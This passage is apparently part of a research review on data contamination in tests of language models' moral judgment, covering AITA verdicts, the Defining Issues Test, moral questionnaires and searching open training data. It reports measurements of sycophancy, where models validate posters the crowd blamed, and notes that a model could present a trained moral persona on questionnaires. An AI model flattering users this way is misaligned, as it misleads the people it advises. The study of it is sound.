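The formula for agreement assumes that recall is always correct and that the recalled posts are typical. Neither is likely. A thread contains dissenting comments, and a model may remember one of those instead of the top comment. The posts it remembers may also be famous ones with an obvious culprit, which it would have judged as the crowd did anyway. Let *c* be the share of recalled verdicts that match the official one, and *b* the agreement that the model would have reached on those posts without recall. The change in its overall agreement is then

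$$\Delta = r(c-b)$$

With *r* = 10%, *c* = 100% and *b* = 70%, recall raises the score by three points, as before. With the same *r* but *c* = 90% and *b* = 85%, it raises the score by half a point. If *c* is smaller than *b*, recall lowers the score.

Partial recall of a post may make one label only somewhat more likely. This changes the verdict only if the model was already close to choosing that label, so partial recall should affect disputed posts most.

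Post-training may also override what a model remembers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of small open models, using several benchmarks, including ELEPHANT. The combined ELEPHANT score rose from 41–53% after pre-training to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Later tuning on people's preferences changed the score by only a few points.

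This is indirect evidence about verdicts. The combined score averages four measures, and only one uses AITA posts. That measure records how often a model emotionally validates a poster whom the crowd blamed, and a model could do this while still recalling the verdict. But the result suggests that tuning can change how a model treats a poster by much more than the few points expected from modest recall.

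The prompt also affects how models respond to a moral dilemma. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, without asking for a judgment, the share of responses that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many responses offered support and practical advice instead. A model that recalls a verdict when asked for a label may not use it when a user only describes the problem, so a contaminated test could misrepresent how the model behaves in ordinary conversation.

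### Is knowledge of the forum contamination?

Using only posts newer than the training data doesn't remove a model's exposure to earlier posts of the same genre. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether that exposure spoils the test or is part of what it should measure.

An example from van Nuenen and Sachdeva shows why the question is difficult. A man's girlfriend, who gets anxiety from caffeine, asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asked if she was sure, and she felt judged. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was the asshole, with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him, although his account of what happened was the same.

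Across the study, such self-justification increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-defence as a reason to doubt the narrator, but acknowledge that this may be specific to the genre. The models may have learned from AITA that readers punish posters who sound sure of themselves, or they may have correctly learned that people who see no fault in their own conduct are sometimes less reliable about the facts.

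The argument for calling this contamination is that the researcher grades the model against the same crowd whose past verdicts it learned from. But people also learn morality from the communities around them, and nobody can judge a quarrel over a wedding invitation without knowing what guests and hosts usually expect of each other. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. The first two plainly depend on having learned what matters to people, so a model without that knowledge would be ignorant rather than impartial.

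It is fair to test knowledge of the forum in a model meant to predict AITA's reactions. But that knowledge is weak evidence that the model will judge well for users in general, because it may consist of rules that work only on the forum. Zhu and Lazar cite a related distinction between moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which requires responding to the right reasons. They think sceptics have overstated the evidence that models perform badly, but they accept that a model can give acceptable answers without responding to the right reasons.

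Experiments could narrow the disagreement. A researcher could change a morally important fact while keeping the style of an AITA post, for instance by making the sister in the Plan B story ask for a cup of coffee. A competent model's verdict should change with the fact. The researcher could also remove the style and keep the facts, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried to do, although they concede that a new point of view can subtly change how intentional an action seems. They propose extending the tests to workplace disputes and legal narratives. If a model agreed with people equally well in those settings, it would be harder to argue that it had only learned the patterns of one forum.

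### Standard moral tests and questionnaires

Psychologists' moral tests have been public for decades, so contamination was a concern before researchers turned to AITA. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) used a test based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. The test presents a dilemma and twelve considerations, and the respondent ranks the four most important. Each of the four that reflects universal principles earns 4, 3, 2 or 1 points according to its rank, and the score is the total multiplied by ten. If only the first and third choices reflect such principles, the score is 60.

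Recall would affect scores here more as it does in mathematics, because the test has a scoring key. A model that had learned which considerations count as principled could choose them and appear morally advanced. Tanmay and colleagues used five of the original dilemmas, which they had to buy, and wrote four new ones to rule out contamination. In one new dilemma, Timmy must choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing a software bug that threatens customers' privacy.

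GPT-4 had the best overall score of the seven models, at about the level of a graduate student, but it did worse than most of the others on one of the new dilemmas. This is very weak evidence that it had benefited from training on the old ones, because it rests on a single dilemma and the new dilemmas also differ in subject and in who classified the considerations. Having to buy the originals gives limited protection against contamination, because the best known of them, in which Heinz considers stealing a drug for his dying wife, appears in many textbooks. Tanmay and colleagues printed their new dilemmas in the paper's appendix, so later models may have trained on those too.

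Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured contamination of questionnaires directly. They tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much a person cares about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These are the average results for that questionnaire:

| Task | Result | Comparison |
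|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the real wording) | 0.17 | 0.30 for a general description of what the item measures |
| Fill in an item's masked keyword | 35% correct | 25% for models near the bottom of the group |
| Name the moral foundation that an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 0.20 for guessing |
| Choose the answer that gives a requested score (average error) | 0.68 | 2.17 for guessing on a six-point scale |

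The first result gives no sign that the models had memorised the wording, though a model would also fail this test if it knew every item but not the item numbers. The last two results are much better than guessing, but a model could achieve that without having seen the questionnaire, by working out that a question about suffering concerns harm. Testing the models on new items written in the same style would show how much of the 0.95 comes from understanding.

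The keyword test is more convincing for some individual models. Across all four questionnaires, GPT-5 filled in 79% of the masked words, compared with 39% for the average model. Many of these words would be hard to guess, such as the missing adjective in a sentence that begins "I see myself as someone who is", so GPT-5 had very probably learned much of the material.

Han and colleagues did not test whether this changes the profile that a model produces when it answers normally. A questionnaire about values has no crowd verdict to copy, but a model that can identify what each item measures could present whatever moral character its developer had trained it to. Its ability to hit a requested score shows only that it could do this.

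Contamination also poorly explains some disagreements between models and people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who had rated 60 situations. The models' predictions correlated strongly with the average human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

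The university's announcement doesn't mention whether the situations or their ratings were public before the models' training ended. If they were, recall could have strengthened the correlation, but it should also have reduced the 52 gaps. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Models that had memorized the averages would have given more varied scores.

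The benchmark MoReBench grades a model's analysis of a dilemma against a list of considerations written by philosophers. Half of its 1,000 dilemmas are public, together with their lists, so recent models could have learned them. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists, three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points, and four small models covered 81 to 86%. The small models all came out before the benchmark appeared in 2025, so they can't have learned its lists, and their results suggest that the leading models didn't need to recall them either. It is a little surprising that a model with only 3 billion parameters did so well, and the automated judge may have accepted loose matches.

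### Searching open training data

With a fully open model, a researcher can search the training data for the test posts instead of inferring exposure from dates or behaviour. Two of the three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, have public pre-training data. The third, Tülu 3, has public post-training data, but it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training data is not public.

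Yang and colleagues tested these models on the 2,000 YTA posts from ELEPHANT, but they don't describe searching the training data for those posts. This omission matters little for their comparison of training stages, because any exposure during pre-training would affect every later version of the same model. It would matter more if the fine-tuning data contained some of the posts or close retellings of them. Other models generated much of that data, so it could contain retellings.

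A search would also make it possible to estimate *r* instead of assuming it:

1. Look for long matching passages from each post, allowing for small changes in wording.
2. Record whether the training data contains only the story or also the comments and verdict.
3. Compare the model's agreement with the crowd on posts found with a verdict and posts not found at all.
4. Make the same comparison with a model that trained on none of the posts, because the posts that people copy most may simply be easier to judge.
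5. Repeat the test after each stage of training, to see whether fine-tuning removes the effect of recall.

The saved versions of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 make the last step practical. A search for matching passages would miss loose retellings, so some posts in the "not found" group might be contaminated. The models are also small (7 billion and 3 billion parameters), and commercial models may recall more.
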